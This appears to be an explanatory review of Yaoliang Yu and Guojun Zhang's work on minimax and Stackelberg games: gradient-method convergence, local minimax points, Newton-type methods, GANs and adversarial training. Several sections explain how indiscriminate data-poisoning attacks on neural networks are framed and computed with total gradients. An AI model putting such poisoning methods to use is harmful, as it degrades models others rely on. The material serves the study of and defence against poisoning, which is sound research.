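# Yaoliang Yu's work on minimax and Stackelberg games and its use in robust machine learning

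## Who is Yaoliang Yu, and why treat robustness as a game?

Yaoliang Yu is a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works on optimisation, generative models and robust machine learning. He received his PhD from the University of Alberta in 2013, was a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University, joined Waterloo in 2016 and became an associate professor in 2021. Since 2019 he has been a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, and has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research awards under Canada's national AI strategy. Yu (2025) says in his *Curriculum Vitae* that he aims to develop "efficient, scalable, and robust algorithms" for machine learning, with formal guarantees. On his home page, *Yaoliang Yu*, he also lists "trustworthy machine learning". His public record on AI safety and risk consists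 of research papers and technical talks, including a 2023 workshop talk, "Data Poisoning: Hype or Real?".

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps working when someone is trying to break it. The opponent might alter the images a classifier receives or slip bad examples into its training data. Testing a model against known attacks only shows how it handles those attacks, and an opponent who can study the model will look for others. Researchers can make a stronger claim by treating the problem as a game. They specify what the opponent may do, what the opponent wants and who moves first, then ask how the model does against the opponent's best move. Yu and his co-authors have worked on the mathematics of such games and on one application, the poisoning of training data.

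### The papers and their authors

The series starts with bilinear games, the simplest case. In *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, presented at ICLR in 2020, Zhang and Yu (2019) worked out exactly when common gradient methods converge in games such as f(x, y) = xy. Guojun Zhang had come to machine learning from theoretical physics and was then a doctoral student at Waterloo under Yu and Pascal Poupart.

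In June 2020 the same three, with Kaiwen Wu, posted *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on faster methods that use second derivatives. They took it to an ICML workshop the following year. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2022), the longest of the theory papers, examines what should count as a solution when the payoff has the irregular shape of a neural network's loss. It was the last to be published, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, though the manuscript already existed in 2020.

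Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Minimax Optimization in Modern Machine Learning* (2021), gathers all three. According to its statement of contributions, Wu helped implement the Newton-type algorithms and Zhang developed the main theory behind them. Much of the work described here under Yu's name is therefore Zhang's doctoral work, with Yu as supervisor and co-author.

In 2022, Yu applied the theory to data poisoning with Yiwei Lu, another of Yu's doctoral students, and Gautam Kamath, a Waterloo colleague who had sat on Zhang's examining committee. Their paper, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, treated poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first. To build their attack, they used total gradient descent ascent, a 1970s method that the Newton paper had analysed and compared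 with its own method.

### Why it matters who moves first

A zero-sum game has two players and one payoff function f(x, y). One player picks x to make f small, and the other picks y to make f large. In machine learning, x and y are usually long lists of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and f is a loss, which measures how badly a model performs.

A saddle point is a pair of choices (a, b) from which neither player gains by changing only their own:

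f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ f(x, b) for every x and every y.

This is the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. It doesn't require either player to move first, because neither would want to change their choice after learning the other's.

In a Stackelberg game, which takes its name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, somebody does move first. A leader commits to a choice, and a follower sees it and makes the best response. Suppose the minimising player leads. Whatever x they choose, the follower will push the payoff up to

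F(x) = max over y of f(x, y),

so the leader should choose the x that makes F smallest. That x, together with a best response y, is a minimax point, and the payoff there is the minimax value. When the maximising player leads, the same reasoning in mirror image gives a maximin point and a maximin value.

In a zero-sum game, moving second is never a disadvantage, since the follower can see the leader's move. So the maximin value is never above the minimax value, and a saddle point can exist only if the two are equal. For payoffs that are convex (bowl-shaped) in x and concave (dome-shaped) in y, the classical minimax theorem makes them equal under mild extra conditions, and the order of moves no longer matters. The theorem doesn't cover neural network losses, which are neither convex in x nor concave in y.

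Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which the order does matter. Let x and y be any real numbers and let

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy.

If the minimising player leads and picks any x other than 0, the follower can make the payoff arbitrarily large by choosing a large enough y of the same sign. The leader's best choice is therefore x = 0, which makes the payoff 0 for every y, so the minimax value is 0.

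If the maximising player leads instead, the follower can respond to any y by choosing the sign of x so that xy is zero or negative. The other two terms don't depend on that sign, and they are lowest at x = 1 and x = −1, where they add up to −1/4. The follower can therefore always hold the payoff to −1/4 or less. The leader's best choice, y = 0, gives exactly −1/4, so this is the maximin value.

The two values differ by 1/4, so there is no saddle point, and each player would gain 1/4 by moving second instead of first. We can also show directly that no saddle point exists. Unless x = 0, the maximising player can raise the payoff by changing y. When x = 0, the slope of the payoff in x equals y, so the minimising player can lower the payoff by changing x unless y = 0 too. But at y = 0 the payoff is x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has a local peak at x = 0, so the minimising player can lower it by moving x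 slightly in either direction.

The usual way to play such games on a computer is gradient descent ascent (GDA). Each player repeatedly takes a small step along the slope of the payoff, one going down and the other going up:

new x = x − α₁ · ∂f/∂x  
new y = y + α₂ · ∂f/∂y

where α₁ and α₂ are step sizes. Apart from the step sizes, the rule treats the players alike, and nothing in it records who leads. It can come to rest only where both slopes are zero. In the example that happens at (0, 0) and nowhere else, so the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are the solutions when the maximising player leads, are not even candidates.

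Practitioners impose the order by giving the follower a much larger step size, or several steps for every step of the leader, so that the follower is always close to a best response. Zhang and colleagues trace this scheme of a fast follower and a slow leader back to work by Uzawa in the 1950s, and present many current algorithms as inexact versions of it. The scheme does not always work. Even on f(x, y) = xy, which has a saddle point, GDA fails to reach it.

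### Three problems written as games

Take adversarial training first, since it is the plainest case of robustness as a game. A change to an image that is too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018, fits the classifier to the worst such changes. Zhang writes the problem, in slightly different letters, as

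min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(v, C(θ, u + δ)) ].

Here u is an image, v is its correct label, and C is the classifier with weights θ. The attacker's change is δ, the loss is ℓ, and E is the average over the data. The set S contains the changes the attacker may make, usually all those below a certain size.

The model being defended is the leader and moves first, which fits the threat because a released model stays fixed while attackers study it. If the attacker instead had to fix every change before seeing the weights, the rule about moving second implies that the loss could only be the same or lower, so doing well in that game would be weaker evidence of robustness. The guarantee also depends on the inner maximum. If training finds only a weak δ, the measured loss understates the worst case, and nobody knows how to find the strongest δ efficiently for neural networks in general.

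The second problem is the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Robustness isn't the aim here. A GAN learns to produce images that look real, and it belongs in this company because the mathematics is the same. A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D gives the probability that an image is real:

min over G of max over D of E[ log D(u) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ],

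where the first average runs over real images u and the second over the noise.

The generator leads and the discriminator follows. If the discriminator is flexible enough, its best response to a given generator is to output, for each image, the density of real images there divided by the sum of the densities of real and generated images. Against that response, the generator's task is to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the real and generated images. At the ideal solution, the two distributions are identical and the discriminator outputs one half for every image.

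This no longer holds if the discriminator moves first. The generator's best reply is then to produce only the images that the discriminator rates most likely to be real, even if that means producing one image over and over. In ordinary GAN training, the two networks take small alternating steps, and it is unclear which of the two games they are playing. This is one reason theorists began to study what counts as a solution.

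In data poisoning the attacker adds examples to the training set. Lu and colleagues study the indiscriminate kind, which aims to lower a model's accuracy across the board rather than on one chosen input. The attacker might place the examples on the web and wait for someone to scrape them, or send them straight to whoever is collecting the data. The game is

max over P of L(V, w(P)), where w(P) is the w that minimises L(T ∪ P, w).

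T is the clean training data, and P is the poison, whose size is a fixed fraction ε of the size of T. The defender trains weights w on both. The attacker measures the damage by the loss L on a separate validation set V.

### What changes when the attacker leads

The attacker leads in poisoning, whereas the defended model leads in adversarial training. In poisoning, the defender trains as usual, which amounts to a best response to the data it receives, so it need not know that there is a game. Only the attacker has to look ahead, by predicting how the poisoned data will affect training.

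This directly affects the computation. Suppose the clean data are 99 numbers with average 0, the poison is a single number p, and the "model" is the number w that minimises the squared error over all 100. Training gives w = p/100. If the validation numbers also average 0, the attacker's payoff is w² plus a constant. If w is held fixed, as in GDA, the payoff doesn't depend on p, so its slope in p is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to move p. If w responds to p, the payoff becomes p²/10,000 plus the constant, with slope p/5,000, so the attacker knows to move p away from 0.

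The second slope is the total gradient, the derivative of the leader's objective that includes how the follower's response changes. It is hard to compute for a neural network because it requires estimating how millions of weights would change if the poison changed slightly. But Lu and colleagues point out that plain GDA gives zero gradients on this problem in practice, as in the toy case, so an attacker who wants to use gradients has to account for the follower's response in some way.

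Poisoning also differs from the other two problems because each player has its own payoff. The defender minimises the loss on the poisoned training set, while the attacker maximises the loss on validation data. The game is therefore non-zero-sum. In optimisation terms, it is a bilevel problem, in which one variable must itself solve an optimisation problem. The rule that moving second never hurts no longer applies.

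Koh and colleagues (2022) turned the problem back into a zero-sum game by having the attacker maximise the defender's training loss. The attacker's gradient is then no longer zero, and the computation gets easier. But the attacker is also rewarded for poison that is hard to fit, even if it doesn't hurt the model on clean data. Lu and colleagues object that this objective need not reflect the poison's effect on test data. Koh and colleagues had addressed this mismatch by steering the attack towards bad weights chosen in advance, but such weights are hard to find for neural networks.

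Researchers had modeled poisoning as a game before Lu and colleagues did, but with different orders of moves. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues set up a game between a classifier and an attacker who move simultaneously, and looked for a Nash equilibrium. In 2009, Liu and Chawla used a Stackelberg game in which the attacker moves first and can alter the whole training set. Lu and colleagues also had the attacker move first, but allowed only a small addition to clean data, which is closer to what someone outside the defender's systems could do.

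To anticipate the defender's response, an attacker who moves first must know a good deal about the defender. This version assumes the attacker has the clean training data and knows the target model's architecture and training procedure, but doesn't have the test set. That is a strong assumption about someone who posts images on the web. Lu and colleagues consider either order of play realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of the threat, and their experiments gave significantly different results when the defender moved first.

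## When do gradient methods converge on the simplest games?

The game f(x, y) = xy has one saddle point, (0, 0), and is simple enough to work through by hand. The slope of the payoff is y in x and x in y. Suppose the players start at (1, 1) and use GDA with step size 0.1.

With simultaneous updates, which Zhang and Yu also call Jacobi updates, both players move from the same previous point, here to (0.9, 1.1). Their squared distance from the solution grows from 2 to 2.02, and every later step multiplies it by 1.01 again, so the players spiral outwards. For a step size α the factor is 1 + α², so a smaller step slows the spiral but can't make the players converge.

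With alternating (Gauss–Seidel) updates, the maximising player updates after seeing the other's new move. The first step again takes x to 0.9, but it now takes y to 1.09. The quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy starts at 1.9 and stays there after every step, so the players circle the solution for ever on an ellipse. Each lap takes about 63 steps, and the squared distance from the solution stays between 1.81 and 2. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved that alternating GDA stays bounded and cycles like this on zero-sum bilinear games.

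Extra-gradient (EG), which Korpelevich published in 1976, adds a look-ahead step. From (1, 1), the players take a trial step to (0.9, 1.1) and compute the slopes there. They then return to (1, 1) and use those slopes for their real move, which takes them to (0.89, 1.09). Their squared distance from the solution falls from 2 to 1.9802, a factor of 0.9901, so the players now spiral inwards. Progress is slow, and they need about 463 steps to cut their distance from the solution tenfold.

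The look-ahead helps because it approximates the proximal point method, in which each player uses the slope at the point they are about to reach. On this game, that method divides the squared distance by 1.01, whereas simultaneous GDA multiplies it by 1.01. Since 1/1.01 is 0.990099, EG gets nearly all of the benefit. Zhang and Yu show that the proximal point method converges on every bilinear game, but practitioners rarely use it because the players have to solve an equation at each step to find the point they will reach.

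### From step sizes to a polynomial

Zhang and Yu's main idea is that any of these methods, on any bilinear game, is a linear dynamical system in which each step multiplies the current position by a fixed matrix. For simultaneous GDA on xy, the matrix has rows (1, −α) and (α, 1). If a method also uses the previous position, that position becomes part of the state and the matrix gets bigger.

The roots λ of each such matrix's characteristic polynomial may be complex. The method converges from every starting point exactly when every root has absolute value below 1. The largest absolute value, r, is the factor by which the error eventually shrinks at each step.

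A general bilinear game has the payoff xᵀEy, where x and y are lists of numbers and E is a matrix. (Extra linear terms only move the solution.) In suitable coordinates the game splits into separate copies of xy, each multiplied by one of the singular values of E, which measure how strongly the players interact in each direction. So it is enough to study one polynomial containing a singular value σ, and to require that its roots pass the test for every σ in the game. For GDA with step sizes α₁ and α₂, the two polynomials are

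simultaneous: (λ − 1)² + α₁α₂σ² = 0  
alternating: (λ − 1)² + α₁α₂σ²λ = 0

The two polynomials differ only by the λ at the end. Zhang and Yu prove that, for the whole family of methods, multiplying the second player's step sizes by λ gives the alternating polynomial.

A theorem that Schur published in 1917 gives inequalities on a polynomial's coefficients that hold exactly when all its roots lie inside the unit circle, so there is no need to compute the roots. For a quadratic λ² + aλ + b, the inequalities are b < 1 and |a| < 1 + b. Simultaneous GDA has b = 1 + α₁α₂σ², which is above 1, and alternating GDA has b = 1, so both violate b < 1 whatever the step sizes.

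Only the product α₁α₂ appears, so the usual larger step for the follower doesn't help. Taking several follower steps in a row doesn't help either, because the slope in y doesn't change while x is fixed, so the steps amount to one longer step. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) shows that varying the step sizes over time also fails if they are never negative. On xy, a simultaneous step with sizes α and β multiplies the area of any patch of starting points by 1 + αβ. The area must shrink for the whole patch to converge to the solution, so at some steps one player must have a negative step size and move in the wrong direction.

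### What fixes the rotation

In Zhang and Yu's version of EG, the trial step has its own size γ and the real step has size α. When both players use the same sizes, EG converges if every σ satisfies

simultaneous: α²σ² + (1 − αγσ²)² < 1  
alternating: αγσ² < 2 and ασ < 2 − αγσ²

and only then. With γ = α, as in Korpelevich's original method, both conditions reduce to α < 1/σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value.

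If α and γ differ, the order of updates matters, and alternating updates aren't always better. When αγσ² = 3/2, simultaneous EG converges for α²σ² up to 3/4, but alternating EG only up to 1/4. Zhang and Yu therefore also require 2αγ + α² < 2/σ₁² to guarantee that alternating EG converges wherever simultaneous EG does. This limits how far the players may look ahead. With both steps at 0.1 on xy, the condition holds easily, since the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 2.

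Optimistic gradient descent (OGD), which goes back to Popov in 1980, uses the previous slope instead of a trial step. Each player moves along the current slope with step α, then moves back along the previous slope with a smaller step β. Simultaneous and alternating OGD can both converge, and the settings that work for alternating OGD strictly include those that work for simultaneous OGD. For example, if only the minimising player uses the previous slope on xy, with β = 0.5, simultaneous OGD converges for α between 0.5 and 0.8, and alternating OGD converges for α between 0.5 and about 1.77.

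Alternating updates converge for more settings than simultaneous ones, but they are not faster at every setting. With α = 0.9625 and β = 0.5722 for both players, alternating updates are slower on the game xy: they multiply the error by 0.817 per step, compared with 0.790 for simultaneous updates.

Momentum adds a multiple β of a player's last move to the next one. In ordinary minimisation, β is positive and speeds up convergence. On bilinear games, momentum never converges with simultaneous updates. It can converge with alternating updates, but only if at least one player's β is negative, so that part of that player's last move is subtracted from the next. If the other player uses no momentum, the exact requirement is −1 < β < 0 and α²σ₁² < 4(1 + β). Gidel and colleagues had already found in 2019 that negative momentum works for particular values, and Zhang and Yu showed that it is necessary.

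### How fast the methods converge

Speed depends on the condition number κ = σ₁/σₙ, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. The players must choose steps that don't overshoot where they interact most strongly, and those steps are then too timid where they interact weakly. The best possible factor for EG is

r = (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1).

For κ = 10 this is 99/101, or about 0.980, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 115 steps. For κ = 100 it takes about 11,500.

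EG approaches this rate with a tiny real step and a huge trial step, keeping αγ at 2/(σ₁² + σₙ²). In the game xy, with α = 0.1 and γ = 10, the distance falls tenfold in one step instead of 463. But this relies on two assumptions that are unrealistic for a neural network. The players must know σ₁ and σₙ to choose the steps, and the slopes must change linearly even far from the current point.

| Method | Simultaneous updates | Alternating updates | Steps to cut the error tenfold at κ = 10 |
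|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | diverges | doesn't converge, can cycle | never |
| EG | can converge | can converge | about 115 for either |
| OGD | can converge | can converge, with more settings | about 1,380 simultaneous, 230 alternating |
| Momentum | never converges | can converge if at least one β is negative | roughly 1,000 alternating |

The two OGD figures differ in more than alternation. The simultaneous figure is for Popov's original version, with α = 2β for both players, while the alternating figure is for a version in which only one player uses memory. Zhang and Yu also searched a grid of settings on xy alone, where κ = 1. The best factor they found for simultaneous OGD was 0.6, while alternating OGD could reach 0, which means it arrives at the solution after a few steps. EG's lead over alternating OGD in the table disappears when both compute the same number of gradients, because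 EG computes two per step and OGD computes one.

### Two small GANs

Zhang and Yu then tried the methods on GANs. The first was a Wasserstein GAN, which measures the distance between real and generated data differently from a standard GAN. It had to learn the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian, using a generator that only adds an adjustable shift to random noise. At the solution, each player's payoff has no curvature in that player's own variable, and the interaction is equally strong in every direction, so this GAN is a bilinear game with κ = 1 near the solution.

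Under alternating updates, Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, diverged. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here means GDA with gradients estimated from random samples, cycled, and EG converged. The theory predicts the results for SGD and EG. It doesn't cover Adam, but Adam normally uses positive momentum for both players, which can't work on a bilinear game. EG also did better with step sizes of 0.02 and 2.0 than with 0.2 for both, as the rate theorem suggests.

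This GAN is a bilinear game near its solution, so its behavior there had to match the theory. But the experiment shows that the predictions still hold with sampling noise and at some distance from the solution.

The second experiment is harder to fit to the theory. An ordinary GAN, with three hidden layers of 256 units in each network, learned a mixture of Gaussians. Alternating updates were faster than simultaneous ones for both GDA and OGD. But even simultaneous GDA converged, which it can't do on any bilinear game. With Adam, simultaneous updates were faster.

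A little curvature could explain why simultaneous GDA succeeded on the mixture GAN. Adding 0.05x² − 0.05y² to xy makes the payoff curve slightly upwards in x and downwards in y. From (1, 1), simultaneous GDA with step 0.1 then moves to (0.89, 1.09), exactly where EG landed on the plain game, and the squared distance is again multiplied by 0.9901. Zhang and Yu did not test this explanation. They judged convergence by looking at generated samples after a few stages of training, on toy data and with one architecture. Their experiments show that the order of updates can matter in a real GAN, but not which order is better for GANs in general.

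### Does alternation still win when the payoff curves?

Later theorists mostly studied strongly-convex-strongly-concave games, in which the payoff curves upwards in x and downwards in y by at least some fixed amount everywhere. GDA converges on these games, so the remaining question is how fast. Guodong Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* that, near the solution, alternating GDA needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number, which is the ratio of the steepest curvature or interaction to the weakest curvature. Simultaneous GDA needs a number proportional to the square of the condition number. Alternating GDA therefore matches the speed of EG and OGD, up to a constant.

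Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, showed that alternating GDA keeps its advantage over simultaneous GDA from any starting point. They used separate condition numbers κₓ and κᵧ for each player's curvature and κₓᵧ for the interaction between players. Up to a constant, simultaneous GDA needs κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ² steps, while alternating GDA needs at most κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ(√κₓ + √κᵧ). If all three condition numbers are 100, these expressions equal 10,200 and 2,200. They also built Alex-GDA, which alternates updates and takes gradients at extrapolated points. It matches EG's rate with half as many gradients and, unlike either form of GDA, converges on bilinear games.

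These results confirm Zhang and Yu's preference for alternation and extend it well beyond the bilinear case. The momentum result has held up less well. In *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025) argue that the failure of simultaneous momentum on bilinear games is not representative. In their model, which replaces the separate steps with a smooth flow, simultaneous momentum converges near a solution under mild conditions, as long as the payoff has some curvature and the step is small enough. For very small steps the best momentum is positive, though negative momentum lets the players take larger steps without diverging. Feng and colleagues also prove that alternation is faster when steps are small and interaction is much stronger than curvature, but they give an example where this advantage can disappear otherwise.

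There is now better evidence on GANs too. Guodong Zhang and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that alternating updates converged faster than simultaneous ones with both optimisers they tried. The correction from OGD helped only when updates were simultaneous. Practitioners usually alternate anyway, so this weakens the bilinear argument for replacing GDA with OGD. Feng and colleagues used Adam on the same photographs and got better images from alternating updates, the opposite of what Zhang and Yu saw with Adam on their mixtures. I give the results on photographs more weight, but two studies on one dataset don't settle the matter.

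Alternation also helps in finite matrix games such as rock-paper-scissors, where each player chooses probabilities, but the guarantee is for the average of all the moves so far. The game xy shows why averaging works. Each step changes x by −αy, so the average of y over T steps is the total change in x divided by −αT. Alternating GDA keeps x bounded, so the average shrinks like 1/T even though the players never stop circling. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proved the 1/T rate for matrix games with an equilibrium in which both players use every action, compared with the known rate of 1/√T for simultaneous GDA. *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (Nan, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to every finite matrix game, with a computer-checked proof. It also gave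 a game with two actions per player in which the latest moves never converge, however small the step.

That makes the result less useful for training neural networks, where people normally want to use the latest weights. The weights can be averaged, but if the payoff isn't convex-concave, the average may be far from any solution. Alternation also doesn't suit every learning rule. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) warns that in regret minimisation, the family of methods behind strong poker programs, some rules that are guaranteed to converge with simultaneous updates may fail with alternating ones.

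Matrix games and strongly-convex-strongly-concave games always have a saddle point, but games with neural network payoffs may not. Local minimax points are the natural substitute, but gradient methods can fail to converge even to some of these.

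## What counts as a solution in a non-convex game, and can training reach it?

At a saddle point, neither player gains by moving while the other stays put. That is the wrong comparison for a leader, whose opponent will respond. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proposed a more suitable local solution in 2020, the local minimax point. In an equivalent form from the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues, a pair (a, b) is a local minimax point if

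- b is a local maximum of f(a, y), and
- for every small enough ε > 0, a is a local minimum of F_ε(x), the largest value of f(x, y) over all y within distance ε of b.

F_ε(x) is the leader's worst case when the follower can move by at most ε. The leader's choice therefore has to be robust to smaller and smaller changes by the follower as ε shrinks towards zero. Zhang and colleagues call this infinitesimal robustness, a term from statistics. Setting ε to zero would fix the follower at b and bring back the condition for a local saddle point, which compares each choice only with nearby ones.

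The payoff q(x, y) = −x² + xy shows the difference. If the leader picks any x other than 0, the follower can make the payoff arbitrarily large, so (0, 0) is a minimax point. It isn't a saddle point, because with y fixed at 0 the payoff is −x², and the leader could lower it by moving either way. If the follower can move by ε, the leader's worst case becomes

F_ε(x) = ε|x| − x²,

which is at least 0 whenever |x| ≤ ε. So x = 0 is a local minimum of F_ε for every ε, and (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

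The range of x over which 0 is the leader's best choice shrinks with ε. When a single range works for every small ε, Zhang and colleagues call the point uniformly local minimax. They prove that for continuous payoffs these points are exactly the local saddle points. A local minimax point therefore fails to be a local saddle point only when the leader's range has to shrink along with the follower's.

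### Testing a point

At a local minimax point of a smooth game without constraints, both slopes are zero. To test such a point, let A and B be the matrices of second derivatives in x and in y (the leader's and follower's Hessians), and let C hold the mixed second derivatives. The point is local minimax if

B is negative definite and A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ is positive definite.

When x and y are single numbers, this means B < 0 and A − C²/B > 0. The first condition puts the follower at a local maximum. The second requires the sum of the leader's curvature A and the effect of the follower's response to be positive. Points that satisfy these conditions are strict local minimax points. Conversely, if B is invertible, every local minimax point satisfies a slightly weaker version, in which B is negative definite and A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ may have zero eigenvalues but no negative ones.

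Zhang and colleagues' paper on Newton-type methods gives the example f(x, y) = −3x² + xy² − y² + 4xy. At (0, 0), A = −6, B = −2 and C = 4, so A − C²/B = 2. A is negative, so (0, 0) is not a saddle point. But the follower's best reply to a small x is about 2x, which makes the payoff about x², so the leader should stay at 0.

A short calculation shows that GDA with small steps converges to this point from nearby if the follower's step is more than three times the leader's. Jin and colleagues proved that GDA converges from nearby to any strict local minimax point if the ratio of the follower's step to the leader's is large enough, and Zhang and colleagues extended this to EG and OGD. This supports the common practice of giving the follower a larger step.

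The test doesn't apply when B is singular (has no inverse). For instance, every second derivative of xy³ − y⁶ is zero at (0, 0), but the point is local minimax because the follower's best reply makes the payoff x²/4. The 2022 paper gives conditions that detect such cases by comparing the square of the slope the leader would face if the follower moved slightly with the payoff the follower would give up by moving. In this example, both equal y⁶, and half their ratio is 1/2, the curvature of x²/4. These curvature conditions matter only in directions where F_ε has zero slope. In −x² + xy, F_ε rises with slope ε on both sides of 0, so (0, 0) is local minimax regardless of the curvature.

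The same paper also covers constraints. If the players choose from closed convex sets, a local minimax point may lie on the boundary, where the slopes needn't be zero. The condition is instead that neither player can make a first-order gain by moving in an allowed direction.

Some games have a minimax point but no local minimax point. One is the earlier quartic example with the players' roles swapped:

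f(x, y) = −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy.

The minimax points are now (0, 1) and (0, −1), and GDA still can't stop at either. The follower's best reply is near 1 when x is slightly negative and near −1 when x is slightly positive. The leader stays at 0 because these replies would leave it worse off if it moved in either direction. The two replies are far apart, so a local comparison around one doesn't take the other into account.

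### Why GDA fails on −x² + xy

In this game the follower's Hessian is zero, so the result for strict points doesn't apply. Simultaneous GDA gives

new x = (1 + 2α₁)x − α₁y  
new y = y + α₂x.

From (1, 1) with both step sizes at 0.1, the players move to (1.1, 1.1) and then (1.21, 1.21), directly away from the solution. Other step sizes can add rotation, but both roots of the characteristic polynomial lie outside the unit circle for every positive α₁ and α₂. With alternating updates, the product of the roots is 1 + 2α₁, so at least one root is always outside the circle. Zhang and colleagues show that momentum doesn't help either.

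EG can succeed because the leader sees some of the follower's response before making the real move. If the leader is at x, the follower's trial step changes y by α₂x, which raises the leader's slope in the direction of x. A large enough α₂ can overcome the outward push from −x². For EG to converge, the trial steps must satisfy

α₂ > 1 + 2α₁,

and the real steps must be small enough relative to them. Equal trial steps can never satisfy this. Korpelevich's original EG, where trial and real steps are the same size, works with steps of 0.02 for the leader and 4 for the follower. The error then eventually shrinks by a factor of about 0.986 per step. OGD has a similar restriction. Even in its most favourable setting, where the step back along the previous slope is almost as large as the step forward, it needs 1 < α₂ < 1/α₁.

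The threshold of 1 is specific to this payoff, and multiplying the payoff by ten would lower the threshold to 0.1. Still, training never converges with very small steps, so the usual theoretical shortcut of replacing steps with a smooth flow would miss the settings that converge. Someone who cuts the step sizes after seeing training diverge could also make convergence impossible.

### The total gradient

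Other methods account for the follower's response directly. Near a strict local minimax point, the follower has a smooth local best response r(x), where the slope in y is zero:

∂f/∂y (x, r(x)) = 0.

This has to stay true as x changes. Differentiating it with respect to x gives Cᵀ + B r′(x) = 0, so

r′(x) = −B⁻¹Cᵀ.

This technique, implicit differentiation, gives the rate at which the response changes without needing a formula for the response itself. The leader's real objective is f(x, r(x)), and by the chain rule its derivative is the total gradient:

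∂f/∂x − CB⁻¹ ∂f/∂y.

In a zero-sum game, ∂f/∂y is zero when the follower plays an exact best response, so the correction is nonzero only when the follower's response is inexact. In data poisoning, the last factor in the correction is the slope of the attacker's own payoff, which needn't be zero when the defender has finished training. Differentiating the leader's objective a second time gives A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ, the matrix in the test above.

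### Newton-type methods

Newton's method divides a slope by the curvature, so it takes long steps in flat directions and short ones in steep directions. Zhang and colleagues built two algorithms on it. In Gradient-Descent-Newton (GDN), the leader takes an ordinary gradient step and the follower then takes a Newton step:

new x = x − α₁ · ∂f/∂x  
new y = y − B⁻¹ ∂f/∂y, computed at the new x.

Close to the solution, one Newton step brings the follower almost to its best response. Complete Newton (CN) keeps the follower's step and replaces the leader's with

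new x = x − (A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x.

The table compares them with three alternatives. Total gradient descent ascent uses the total gradient for the leader, while Follow-the-Ridge corrects the follower's step for the leader's move. GDA-20 takes 20 follower steps for each leader step. The condition number κ_L is the ratio of largest to smallest curvature in A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ, and κ_F is the same ratio for B. The error factors assume the best step sizes, and the times come from a small GAN trained on handwritten digits.

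| Method | Error factor per step near a strict local minimax point | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| GDA-20 | depends on both κ_L and κ_F | 2.78 |
| Total gradient descent ascent | (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), with κ the larger of κ_L and κ_F | 6.08 |
| Follow-the-Ridge | the same | 6.22 |
| GDN | (κ_L − 1)/(κ_L + 1) | 4.46 |
| CN | error roughly squares every two steps | 7.04 |

If κ_L is 10 and κ_F is 10,000, total gradient descent ascent needs about 11,500 steps to cut the error tenfold, whereas GDN needs about 12. These rates hold only near the solution, so Zhang and colleagues suggest running GDA first and switching later.

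Storing B would be impossible for a large network, so the algorithms approximate B⁻¹ ∂f/∂y with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of B with a vector. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights, as it does for GDA, but each step needs several such products.

The first experiments trained GANs to learn the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian. When its variances were 1 and 0.05, every existing method slowed down severely, while CN reached the limit of computer precision within a few iterations. A second GAN learned the covariance of a Gaussian with variances 1 and 0.04. In this problem κ_F exceeded 10,000, and again only GDN and CN converged quickly. The solution was not a saddle point, and it only approximately met the definition of a strict local minimax point because one eigenvalue was very slightly negative.

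The researchers also trained deep networks, with several hundred thousand weights in total, on a mixture of eight Gaussians. Starting from the weights GDA produced, GDN and CN brought the discriminator's output to one half almost everywhere. On images of the digits 0 and 1, GDN reduced the gradients faster than EG, GDA-20 and both total-gradient methods, even when measured by running time, and CN was faster still.

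This is good evidence that poor conditioning slows GAN training and that using second derivatives can fix this near a solution. It is weaker evidence for using the methods at scale, because the digit networks had two hidden layers of 512 units and the researchers judged the digits by eye. A small gradient shows that training has settled, but the generated images could still be poor.

### Does adversarial training fit the theory?

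The convergence theorems assume a payoff with continuous second derivatives and no constraints. Adversarial training often meets neither assumption, because it limits the size of each perturbation and many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input and so have no derivative at 0.

If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the best attack on a linear classifier changes every pixel by the full ε, in a direction that depends on the sign of that pixel's weight. The slope of the loss with respect to the perturbation isn't zero at that limit, so the equation behind the total gradient fails. A small change in the weights usually leaves the attack the same, but when a weight changes sign, the best change to that pixel jumps from ε to −ε. The optimality conditions in the 2022 paper allow for solutions at the limit, but its convergence theorems don't.

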